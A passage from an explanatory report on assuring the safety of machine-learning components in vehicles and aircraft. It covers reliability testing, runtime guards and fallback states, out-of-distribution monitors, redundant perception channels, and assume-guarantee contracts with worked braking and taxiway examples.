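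A perfect record may even result from bad testing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that the test generation procedure may systematically avoid the inputs on which the system fails. For example, every volunteer in the quarry might have worn an orange vest, and the network might have learned to detect vests. More tests with volunteers in orange vests would not reveal this, so the assessor needs other evidence to rule it out.

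### Changes that void the count

Failure-free hours count as evidence only for one version of a component in one environment. If the owner of a thousand machines retrains their network every month, each version accumulates at most 720,000 hours. The best possible bound on the failure rate is then one failure in 240,000 hours, about 40 times the target rate of one in ten million hours, however many years the fleet runs.

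A change in another constituent can have the same effect. Suppose the supplier of the quarry's wheel loaders updates the loaders' software, and they begin to stop more often. Workers now walk out to restart them, so people step into the haulers' paths ten times as often. The camera network is then allowed only one miss in 2,000, instead of one in 200. The workers also emerge from behind loaders, which was rare in the tests, so the old error rate may no longer apply.

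Discarding test results from the old version of a component would waste relevant evidence, since the new version often resembles it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this case. How much the old results count depends on how confident the assessor is about the relation between the two versions' failure rates, for instance that the new version is no worse, and on how much new testing has been done. That confidence is hard to justify for a retrained network, which may have become worse on some inputs. Under AMLAS, the team has to repeat the deployment stage for every update.

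### Reliability from small regions

Counting trials treats the network as a black box. Dong and colleagues extract more from each test image by also examining the images close to it. Their method combines this robustness evidence with the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
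2. Estimate from operational data the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls in cell *i*.
3. Sample many inputs within the cell and record the proportion λᵢ that the network misclassifies.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add the results, so that λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ.

The result λ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input. Dong and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial problem whose inputs are points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The average error rate over all cells was 0.30 per cent. It rose to 0.49 per cent when weighted by the operational profile, because the errors were concentrated near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were also most common. The ordinary test error was 1.8 per cent.

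They give an upper bound only slightly above 0.49 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence. By their formula, that bound is correct only if the figure they list as the variance is really the standard deviation. If the figure is the variance, the bound is about 0.88 per cent.

Photographs have too many cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues use another neural network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from those numbers, and test a random sample of cells. On two standard image collections and in the underwater simulation, adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately misleading images, reduced the estimated error rate. On a real wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, the same training cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The researchers warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness and make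 the network less reliable overall.

The method depends on seven assumptions. Several are technical conveniences, such as that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, that estimates for different cells are independent, and that sampling is the main source of uncertainty when only some cells are tested. Two others are that inputs with different correct labels lie a measurable distance apart, and that a small enough cell therefore has a single correct label.

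The remaining two assumptions could seriously mislead an assessor. One is that the collected data represent actual use. Developers usually balance their training data across categories, so rare objects are over-represented, and actual use also changes whenever another constituent system changes the traffic. The other is that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. Most cells contain no labelled example, so the method takes the network's majority answer as the correct label. If the network is consistently wrong throughout such a cell, the method rates it as nearly perfect there. Dong and colleagues recognise the danger and suggest paying people to label more data.

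Even a sound estimate covers only classification, not whether the network places an object correctly, detects it in time or keeps track of it. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) say in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that an average rate is also not enough when failures coincide. They recommend an overall error rate only if the perception component's failures are unrelated to those of other components, and otherwise a figure for the particular input, such as the error rate of its cell. Engineers would need that input-specific figure for ten haulers that share a network.

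### New methods, or stricter use of old ones

Bensalem and colleagues believe that AI needs new methods of assurance. Engineers can hope to make conventional safety-critical software free of faults, but they cannot realistically hope for this in a neural network, where failures are easy to find. In 2023 some verification techniques could handle networks of about 10,000 hidden neurons, while modern networks had millions. Bensalem and colleagues propose pairing the network with a runtime monitor that compares each new input with recorded successes and failures. The pair would have a statistical guarantee that, with confidence above 1 − δ, its error rate is at most ε. The researchers had not yet derived this combined guarantee, so the proposal was a research programme that engineers could not yet apply.

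Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that people blame AI for problems that come from operating in an open world. They describe an automated car passing a row of parked vehicles as a hidden pedestrian is about to step out. If nobody specified that parked vehicles can hide people, the car is dangerous whether a neural network or a handwritten program controls it. Ordinary safety analysis can find this omission and turn it into a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas.

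McDermid and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that established methods remain valid but need additions. Their example of the Docklands Light Railway in London supports the view of Nolte's group. Its trains have long run without drivers and have a good safety record, in an environment where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control all movement. An example in Hawkins and colleagues' guidance also supports this view. Engineers used a constraint solver to prove that a neural network advising drones how to avoid collisions gives consistent alerts. They could prove this even though the network was learned, because its input is a few well-defined numbers.

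An open world is only part of the difficulty. Once engineers know about the hidden pedestrians, they can correct a handwritten rule and retest only what depends on it, but they have to check a retrained network as a whole. Proofs about images also provide little evidence about the conditions that matter. Hawkins and colleagues note that engineers learn little about how a network performs in rain from knowing that its answer survives a change of 0.06 in each pixel of one image.

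Both camps are therefore right about different parts of the work. Stricter use of existing methods would improve the requirements, where many of the omissions have nothing to do with learning. Gathering evidence that a network meets those requirements needs new methods, and Nolte and colleagues accept that datasets and model performance raise problems specific to AI. They also point out that ISO/PAS 8800, the carmakers' specification for safety and AI, assumes that engineers have already written the system's safety requirements but gives no specific method for tracing them to measures of a network's performance.

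## Guards, monitors and fallback behaviour

No matter how carefully a neural network is tested, it will meet situations in service that the tests did not cover. Engineers can limit the harm with a guard, a simpler and better understood mechanism that checks the network's decisions while it runs and overrides the dangerous ones. The safety of the machine then depends mainly on the guard, and the network only has to be good enough that the guard rarely needs to act.

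In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They recommend treating AI components as untrusted black boxes, because nobody knows exactly how they work. In their view, making the components themselves trustworthy is intrinsically difficult, and attempts to do so typically provide little credible assurance.

### The runtime-assurance loop

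Engineers call the usual design runtime assurance, or Simplex. Suppose a driverless hauler is approaching a steep drop at the edge of a quarry. Several times a second, the software goes through these steps:

1. The AI planner proposes an action, such as driving on at 5 metres per second.
2. A checker predicts the hauler's position and speed at the next check if it takes that action.
3. The checker calculates whether a simple backup controller, which can only brake, could still keep the hauler inside the safe set from there. The safe set contains all the states that the engineers accept, and here it ends at the drop.
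4. If the backup could do so, the AI's action goes ahead. If not, the backup takes over immediately.
5. The AI regains control once the hauler is well inside the safe set again.

The loop is sound only if the guard switches to the backup while the backup can still recover. A hauler that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 5²/(2 × 2) = 6.25 metres to stop from 5 metres per second. If the checker and the brakes take half a second to respond, it travels another 2.5 metres, for a total of 8.75 metres. If the AI is accelerating at 1 metre per second squared during that half second, the total is about 10.2 metres. A guard that waits until the hauler is 8 metres from the drop therefore acts too late, even though the hauler is still on safe ground.

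Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, express this condition as a single number. Let *h* be the machine's margin to the nearest limit. Let *h*_b be its margin inside a smaller backup set, where the backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely. For the hauler, this means standing still on firm ground. The checker simulates the backup controller for *T* seconds from the current state *x*, and φ(θ) is the simulated state after θ seconds. The recovery margin is then

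*h*_I(*x*) = min{ *h*_b(φ(*T*)), the smallest value of *h*(φ(θ)) for θ between 0 and *T* }.

If the margin *h*_I is zero or more, the backup would stay within every limit throughout and finish in a state that it can maintain. The checker accepts an action only if the margin will still be at least zero at the next check. Otherwise, the backup takes over, starting from a state in which it is known to succeed. The hauler can therefore never reach a state from which the backup would fail, whatever the AI proposes.

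This argument assumes an accurate model of the hauler's motion, a correct measurement of its position, and a working backup. The checker also has to finish its prediction in time, which is why *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses the limited computing budget during operation. The same paper explains that the scheme is practical because the backup does not have to match the AI's abilities. The hauler's backup cannot deliver rock, but it may be small enough for engineers to verify completely.

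*Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), designed for aircraft flying over cities, includes the recovery in each candidate plan. The plan follows the normal planner until a switch time and the backup controller after it, so every plan that passes the check includes a safe ending.

### What the flight trials found

Singletary and colleagues tested their guard, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. Its backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching abruptly between them. The backup's share is e^(−β*h*_I), where *h*_I is the margin to a limit and β sets how sharply the share rises near that limit. With β = 1, the backup has 5 per cent of the control at a margin of 3, 37 per cent at a margin of 1, and all of it at zero.

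The trials took place in September 2024 and covered 14 test points in five flights. The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and Guardrails passed every test point, with small flaws. The measured load exceeded the limits by fractions of a g, because the guard limited the commanded load and the aircraft's real response was more complicated than modelled. The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the guard began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor. A stronger guard would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

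A human pilot supplied the commands in these tests, so the results do not show how the guard would work with an AI. Fourteen successes are also weak statistical evidence. Even if the tests had been independent random trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate would be about 19 per cent. Most of the support for Guardrails comes from mathematics that models the aircraft as a single point flying without wind.

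*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes NASA trials of an eight-motor drone fitted with a guard that worked independently of its commercial autopilot. In 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the guard only recorded what it would have done. In 54 more flights, up to October 2023, it controlled the autopilot. On the automated flights, the drone met several hazards in turn. The guard responded to each, and a human pilot then steered the drone past the hazard and restarted the route. Many of the hazards were artificial, since the buildings and crowds existed only in software and the team did not damage the motors or the autopilot.

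Neither trial used a faulty AI component, but Cofer's *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins that did. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a way for a test aircraft to avoid an intruder, and the guard predicted the paths of both aircraft and selected a plan. In one scenario, the network was intentionally defective. Such defects can also arise unintentionally. A formal analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network found that the aircraft did not always turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* summarises another demonstration, in which a neural network steered a taxiing aircraft and the guards kept it safe despite defects in the network.

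In the F-16, the drone and the collision-avoidance demonstration, the guards had the advantage of limiting quantities that conventional instruments could measure, such as altitude, satellite-derived position and battery voltage. The drone's guard also had a database of obstacles, and the intruder aircraft broadcast its position by radio. A driverless car has no comparable source for a pedestrian's position.

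### When the guard needs AI to see

A guard can check a car's planned actions with ordinary, well-tested software, but to do so it needs information about the surrounding road users. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats this need as the main difficulty. If the information comes from the car's AI perception system, and that system has missed a pedestrian, neither the planner nor the guard will account for the pedestrian.

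A guard that relies on the same software as the system it monitors can fail along with that system. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle", "other" and "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path. A guard using that software would have lacked a correct prediction too.

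Engineers can build a guard without AI by giving it a radar and letting it only brake. They can verify such a guard, but it is crude. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, tests by the American Automobile Association found that current automatic braking is somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. The guard can also brake when it should not. For example, if the main system recognises a cardboard box ahead and prepares to drive over it, the radar guard detects an unknown obstruction and brakes hard, which may cause a collision from behind.

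Bloomfield and Rushby propose combining several imperfect layers, as nuclear power stations do. A station has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range while it continues to run, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to be reliable enough to guarantee safety. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns less frequent, which matters because they are disruptive and expensive.

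In a car, the middle layer could be a second AI system used only for safety. It might have its own sensors and perception software, which would detect objects without classifying them and add a generous margin around each. Such a system would have moved the car into another lane well before the car reached the cardboard box. The simple braking guard would remain as the last layer.

The report sets out eight arrangements, and six of them show the main differences.

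| Arrangement | Assurance it can provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI perception and planning with no guard | None | Everything depends on the AI |
| A guard on actions that shares the AI's picture of the road | None | It misses whatever the AI misses |
| The same guard, with a picture built by two different perception systems | Weak | Both may miss the same thing |
| A conventional backup guard alone | Strong where simple sensors are enough | Crude and possibly frequent interventions |
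| Two perception systems, a guard on actions and a conventional backup | Strong, because of the backup | The backup must still cover every hazard |
| The same, with several backups for different conditions | Strong, if the choice of backup is also reliable | Choosing the wrong backup |

The last row uses what Bloomfield and Rushby call micro-ODDs, which are very narrow operational design domains. Radar with emergency braking might suit slow traffic. On a motorway, cameras with conventional image processing could detect hazards further ahead, and the guard could reduce speed gently. Each backup then handles a simpler task, but a detector has to recognise the current conditions reliably. Engineers can sometimes simplify the domain instead. For example, an autonomous shuttle on its own fenced track does not need an AI perception system.

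If the main AI takes a hauler into a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, and the AI safety layer resolves nine in ten of these, the backup has to act once in 10,000 hours. If the backup fails in one case in 1,000, there will be one accident in ten million hours. But it must achieve that failure rate in the situations the other layers could not handle, which are likely to be the hard ones. Testing it in ordinary conditions would underestimate its failure rate.

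This also weakens the contrast between safe AI and safe use of AI. Crude interventions by the backup are tolerable only if the AI layers make them rare, so the AI still has to be good. Bloomfield and Rushby accept in the longer report that the two approaches lie on a continuum and that both are needed when a guard depends on AI perception.

### The arithmetic of two channels

In theory, using two perception systems can greatly reduce the number of people missed. If each system misses one person in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same person in only one case in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

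Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures have a cause that affects both, such as glare or a gap in a shared dataset. These shared causes make both systems fail together in 0.1 × 0.001 of cases, or one in 10,000. Coincidence adds another (0.9 × 0.001)², or about 0.8 in a million. The total is still about one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate calculated for independent failures.

Adding a third system with the same shared weakness barely helps, because it almost eliminates coincidental failures but leaves common-cause failures at one in 10,000. Reducing the shared fraction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent helps much more, bringing the total down to about 1.1 in 100,000. Money for a third copy of a network would usually be better spent on making the second one different, for instance by using another type of sensor and separately collected data.

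Engineers rarely know the shared fraction. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that there is no feasible way to validate independence, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. They doubt, for example, that any test set included a case like the one in San Francisco, where another car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a driverless Cruise taxi.

Finding evidence against independence takes far less testing than finding evidence for it. With a shared fraction of 10 per cent, engineers can expect about three joint failures in 30,000 encounters, compared with 0.03 if the systems were independent. Even one joint failure in a test of that size is therefore strong evidence against independence. To show that joint failures are as rare as one in a million, the engineers would need three million encounters without any.

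### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A guard can also intervene before the AI makes a mistake, if a runtime monitor recognises that an input is unlike the training data. Many monitors use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input *x* lies from the average μ of the training data while allowing for the usual relations between measurements:

*d* = √[(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)].

The matrix Σ records how much each measurement varies and how strongly the measurements are correlated. Suppose a monitor describes camera images by brightness and contrast, each scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. An image that scores 2 on both has a distance of about 2.1, but one that scores 2 on brightness and −2 on contrast has a distance of about 8.9, because bright images with low contrast are rare in the training data. Monitors in practice use many more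 numbers. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) computes the distance from 1,056 of them for a robot that scoops rice.

The method works best on inputs that are very different from the training data. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that it often misses unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that the method also assumes the training data form a roughly elliptical cloud. Another kind of monitor uses a network trained to reconstruct familiar inputs and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor, but the network can reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs too well to trigger the alarm.

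Engineers must choose the distance threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measures both the delay before an alarm and the average time between false alarms. A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in 1,000 raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

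The rates in recent work are often far worse than that. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operational design domain. Another compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edge content with the training data. The third looked for unusual signals inside the network. By a strict standard, the network was wrong on 20 per cent of the 2,212 ordinary test images. The percentages below are calculated from the published rates.

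| Monitor | Share of the network's errors caught | Good results rejected, as a share of all images | Share of alarms that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 16% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Signals inside the network | 20% | 7% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 31% | 24% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would be right about 20 per cent of the time, so the first two monitors were hardly better than chance at finding errors in ordinary images. All three together caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected so many correct results that the error rate among the remaining images fell only from 20 to 18 per cent. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reduce availability too much for safety-critical use. They deliberately chose a simple monitor for the image statistics, so a more sophisticated one might perform better.

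The image monitor was much more useful on degraded images. With the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images and the image monitor rejected all of them. The monitor inside the network caught only 6 per cent of those errors, probably because the noise disturbed the signals it relied on. In heavy fog, the image monitor was overcautious, rejecting about 95 per cent of images although the network was right on 71 per cent. With moderate frosted-glass blur, the network's error rate almost doubled, but the image monitor caught only about 15 per cent of the errors.

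Monitors do better with data that follow a regular pattern. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran et al., 2026) describes a learned monitor for the messages that a car's internal computers send one another. It detected more than 80 per cent of many types of attack, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. Cars send these messages constantly, so even this rate could produce frequent false alarms unless the software waits for several detections in a row before raising one.

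### Fallback states among other systems

After an alarm, the machine needs a fallback state, and the NASA drone had three. It landed immediately if its battery had less than 200 seconds of flying time left or its satellite reception failed. It flew to an assigned landing point if it lost the pilot's radio link, and it hovered if it came within 50 feet of an obstacle. If several hazards coincided, the guard prioritised landing immediately, then flying to the assigned landing point, then hovering.

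This order also fits what each fallback needs. The drone could switch to an immediate landing from any state. Hovering required working navigation, and the assigned landing required both working navigation and valid coordinates. A fallback is of little use if it depends on the part that has failed. The robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout had this weakness because they waited for remote staff who were already overloaded.

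In a system of systems, a fallback that protects one machine can harm another, as when a stopped robotaxi blocks a fire engine. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a self-driving car can increase the risk to others without being in a collision, and a guard against collisions does not detect such cases.

Guards can also undermine one another. Suppose a lorry is following another company's lorry, both at 15 metres per second. The rear lorry reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the front lorry brakes equally hard, a gap of 7.5 metres is just enough to avoid a collision. Then the front lorry's owner installs a better emergency guard that brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The front lorry now stops in 14 metres, while the rear one still needs 30, so the gap has to be at least 16 metres. The new guard makes the front lorry safer in its owner's tests but invalidates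 the rear lorry's recovery calculation.

False alarms in a fleet are manageable as long as they are independent. If each of 20 vehicles stops wrongly once in 200 hours and takes five minutes to restart, two or more are stopped at once for about one minute in 30,000. But if they all use the same monitor, a fog bank can stop nearly all of them together, as the 95 per cent rejection rate in heavy fog suggests. A middle layer like the one in a nuclear power station would help by letting vehicles first slow down, then drive to separate refuges, and stop in the lane only as a last resort. Vehicles could also use digital certificates to signal how far others may still rely on them.

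Guards on individual vehicles do not detect every bad instruction from a coordinator. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduced random faults into the high-level commands of a simulated car. It found that guarding the vehicle's immediate safety was not enough to keep the mission correct, and recommends a separate check on the commands. For example, a traffic centre might send every car into the same closed street, and each car's guard would allow this because the car was not about to hit anything.

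Engineers can deal with some of these problems by changing the safe set. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) defines safe emergency braking by the condition EB(*S*) ⊆ *S*, which means that braking from any state in the safe set *S* leaves the car in *S*. If *S* excludes only collisions, a car that has stopped in the middle of a junction satisfies the condition. If *S* also excludes standing in a junction, the checker has to make the car wait until there is room on the far side, as careful drivers do.

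The owner can only add needs that it knows about. Rueß and Burton question whether safety engineers who study one vehicle are analysing the right system when that vehicle interacts with cars from other manufacturers. A robotaxi company can easily exclude junctions and fire station entrances, but it can exclude the route a fire engine will need in ten minutes only if the fire service shares that route.

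## Contracts and proofs that combine guarantees from several systems

A robotaxi company and a fire service can keep out of each other's way without exchanging designs. Suppose the fire service announces each route two minutes in advance. The company assumes that the announcement will come in time and guarantees that, if it does, its cars will be off that route before the engine arrives. Engineers call this pairing of an assumption with a guarantee a contract.

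Contracts let engineers verify a large system in pieces. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic rule that engineers may connect one component to another if the first one's guarantees satisfy the second one's assumptions.

### Satisfaction, refinement and composition

Formally, a behaviour is a complete record of what happens at an interface over time, including every speed and message. The assumption *A* is the set of behaviours in which the surroundings do what the owner expects. The guarantee *G* is the set of behaviours that the owner promises. If *M* is the set of all behaviours in which a system can take part, the system satisfies the contract (*A*, *G*) when

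*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*.

If the surroundings break the assumption, the owner has promised nothing. Engineers usually make this explicit by adding every behaviour outside *A* to *G*, and the next two rules use guarantees in that form.

A contract (*A*′, *G*′) refines (*A*, *G*) if *A* ⊆ *A*′ and *G*′ ⊆ *G*, which means that it requires no more of the surrounding systems and guarantees at least as much. Any system that satisfies the refined contract also satisfies the original, so an owner can install a new version that satisfies the refined contract without asking the owners of neighbouring systems to recheck anything.

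Two systems with contracts (*A*₁, *G*₁) and (*A*₂, *G*₂) together guarantee *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂. What they still need from everyone else is the largest set *A* for which

*A* ∩ *G*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ and *A* ∩ *G*₁ ⊆ *A*₂.

The outside world therefore has to supply only the part of each system's assumption that the other system does not already ensure.

Combining two guarantees can go wrong when each depends on the other. Suppose each of two lorries guarantees to keep to its own side of a quarry road, provided the other does. If both drive down the middle, neither breaks its contract, because each one's assumption has failed. Engineers can remove this circularity by making each guarantee depend on the other lorry's past behaviour. Each lorry then guarantees to be on its own side at the next moment if the other has been on its side up to now. If both start on the correct side, it follows by induction that both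 stay there.

Contracts suit owners who will not share their designs, because a contract discloses only what crosses the interface. Each owner can also choose how to verify its own system. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a research workshop, gives the example of a rover with four subsystems linked by contracts, where engineers verify each subsystem with the technique that fits it best. The report also warns that a mathematical proof and a set of tests give different degrees of confidence, and that nobody has a settled way to combine them into one figure.

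### A braking contract and the update that breaks it

Two vehicles from different companies are travelling one behind the other at 20 metres per second. The lead vehicle's owner guarantees that the vehicle never brakes harder than 7 metres per second squared and that it sends a radio warning within 0.1 seconds of starting to brake. The follower needs another 0.2 seconds to receive the warning and apply its own brakes, which slow it at 5 metres per second squared.

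The leader stops in 20²/(2 × 7) = 28.6 metres. The follower travels 20 × 0.3 = 6 metres before it brakes and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it needs a gap of about 46 − 28.6 = 17.4 metres. The follower's owner sets the gap at 18 metres and guarantees that the follower will not hit the leader, assuming that the leader's two guarantees hold, neither vehicle exceeds 20 metres per second and the road is dry.

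Later, the leader's supplier adds a check against false warnings, which delays each warning by half a second. The total delay rises from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, so the follower, though unchanged itself, now needs a gap of about 27.4 metres. At the old gap of 18 metres, it would hit the leader at nearly 10 metres per second, or about 35 kilometres an hour.

The supplier would catch this before release by applying the refinement rule, which only requires comparing the new version with its published contract. The contract promises a warning within 0.1 seconds, and the new version takes 0.6 seconds. The supplier doesn't need to know who is following or how they brake. The same comparison would reject a stronger emergency brake, since the follower would need 21 metres if the vehicle ahead braked at 8 metres per second squared.

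The leader's owner may be reluctant to guarantee that it will never brake harder than a stated limit, since harder braking protects the leader's passengers. A looser guarantee would leave room for future updates, but the follower would have to keep a longer gap. If the leader's original contract had guaranteed a warning within 0.6 seconds, the update would not have broken any guarantee, but the follower would have driven about 10 metres further back the whole time.

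A contract also covers only the conditions its writers thought to include. If they leave out wet roads, the vehicles can collide even though the arithmetic is correct.

### Putting a perception network into a proof

A perception network is usually right but occasionally very wrong, so engineers can't set a limit on its error as they can on a braking rate, which they can measure. One approach is to prove that the vehicle is safe as long as the network's error stays below some bound. But *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a contract gives no measure of safety when the error exceeds the bound.

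An alternative is to put the network's measured mistakes into the proof. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. From a camera image, TaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. The analysis went as follows:

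1. The researchers divided the taxiway into five bands and the aircraft's heading into three: left, straight and right.
2. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted how often it reported each band for each true one.
3. They turned the counts into probabilities. Of 7,035 images in which the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network read 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right, which gives 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.
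4. They joined these probabilities to simple models of the controller and the aircraft. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one.
5. A program called PRISM calculated the chance that the aircraft would stray more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees from it.

The table of probabilities replaces both camera and network, so the size of the network makes no difference to the calculation.

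The probability of one path can be calculated by hand from the published figures. An aircraft that is on the centre line and pointing straight has about a 27 per cent chance of making an unnecessary right turn, mostly because the network misclassifies "straight" as "left". That turn leaves the aircraft right of centre and pointing right. If the network then misclassifies its position as central and its heading as left, the controller turns it right again, past the 35-degree limit. The chance of this second mistake is about 3.7 per cent, including some rarer misclassifications. The aircraft therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of following this path past the limit after only two decisions.

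No airport could accept this rate, but it reflects the coarseness of the model as well as the quality of the network. In the model, a single turn moves the aircraft a whole band sideways, while a real aircraft would move gradually and have more chances to correct its course.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that inspects signals inside the network and rejects images the network is likely to misread. About 82 per cent of the images passed. Among those, accuracy rose from 70 to 76 per cent for heading and from 62 to 66 per cent for position, and the calculated risk of leaving the safe limits fell. After a rejection, the system takes another picture. In the model, it gives up after ten rejections in a row.

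The paper treats the very small chance of giving up as a sign that this mechanism works. With 17.9 per cent of images rejected, the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about three in 100 million. But that figure is correct only if the rejections are independent, and when a camera is pointing into a low sun, an image taken just after a rejected one will probably be rejected too.

The error rates are estimates, so the researchers tried to calculate confidence intervals for the final result. PRISM could handle 30 steps in under a tenth of a second, but the interval calculation could not get beyond four steps in two hours. The calculation also left out mistakes that never occurred in the data. For instance, the network classified none of 2,101 left-pointing images as right-pointing, but by the 3/*n* rule its true rate for that mistake could still be about 0.14 per cent.

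### Errors that repeat

The 2023 study pooled TaxiNet's images from bright and dark conditions. Watson and colleagues separated them and found that the network classified the heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones. In dark images taken when the aircraft was centred and straight, the network classified it as pointing left more often than it gave the correct heading.

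They then calculated the chance of failure over two 20-step stretches under different combinations of light. Each figure below is the worst case among starting positions that have at least a 90 per cent probability of fitting the description.

| Light in the two stretches | Start centred and straight | Start near the centre | Start at the far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
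| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Pooled data | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

For a good start, the pooled figure is ten times too high in daylight and far too low in the dark. An operator who knew only the pooled figure might reject the system, even though restricting it to daylight would remove most of the risk. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the absolute values literally because the models are highly simplified, but the contrast between light and dark is large enough to matter.

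The method uses contracts that cover successive stretches of time. Each contract has an assumption about where the aircraft starts, a guarantee about where it ends up if it has not failed, and a limit on the chance of failure. If the first stretch fails with probability at most ε₁ and leaves the aircraft where the second stretch's assumption holds, and the second fails with probability at most ε₂, the two together fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂). An engineer can analyse each kind of stretch once and reuse the result in any order. For an unpredictable mixture of bright and dark, however, the limit is 30.6 per cent per stretch. After five stretches, the method guarantees only that the chance of failure is below 84 per cent, which is too weak to be useful.

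The pooled model misleads partly because it assumes the light changes at random at every step. Real darkness lasts, so the errors it causes come in runs. Splitting the data by lighting removes that assumption, but within each half the model still draws a new error at every step, whether or not the network misread the previous image.

Suppose a network misreads 1 per cent of frames, and three misreadings in a row put a car in danger. If errors are independent, the chance that any given three consecutive frames are all wrong is 0.01³, or one in a million. If each error repeats in the next frame with probability 0.9, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.8 per cent. At ten frames a second, a network with independent errors would produce such a run about once in 28 hours, while an equally accurate network with repeating errors would produce about 29 an hour.

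Clustered errors are sometimes less dangerous than independent ones. If a single misread frame were enough to cause harm, a 30-second trip would have a 95 per cent chance of containing one when errors are independent, but only about 27 per cent when they cluster. Engineers therefore need to know whether the rest of the system can tolerate an isolated error before they can tell whether assuming independence overstates or understates the risk.

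A proof can account for errors that repeat across frames if each state records whether the last frame was wrong and the proof uses different error probabilities in the two cases. Measuring those probabilities requires continuous video, because a collection of separate images, however large, contains no information about how long errors last.

### Uncertain rates and unfamiliar places

A measured error rate may also be wrong because it was based on too few images. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace each rate with an interval and calculate the worst result that any rates within the intervals could produce. For a car approaching an obstacle, they divide the distance into bands and calculate an interval for the chance of detection in each. With 100 bands, engineers need 99.95 per cent confidence in each interval to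 have 95 per cent confidence that all of them are right.

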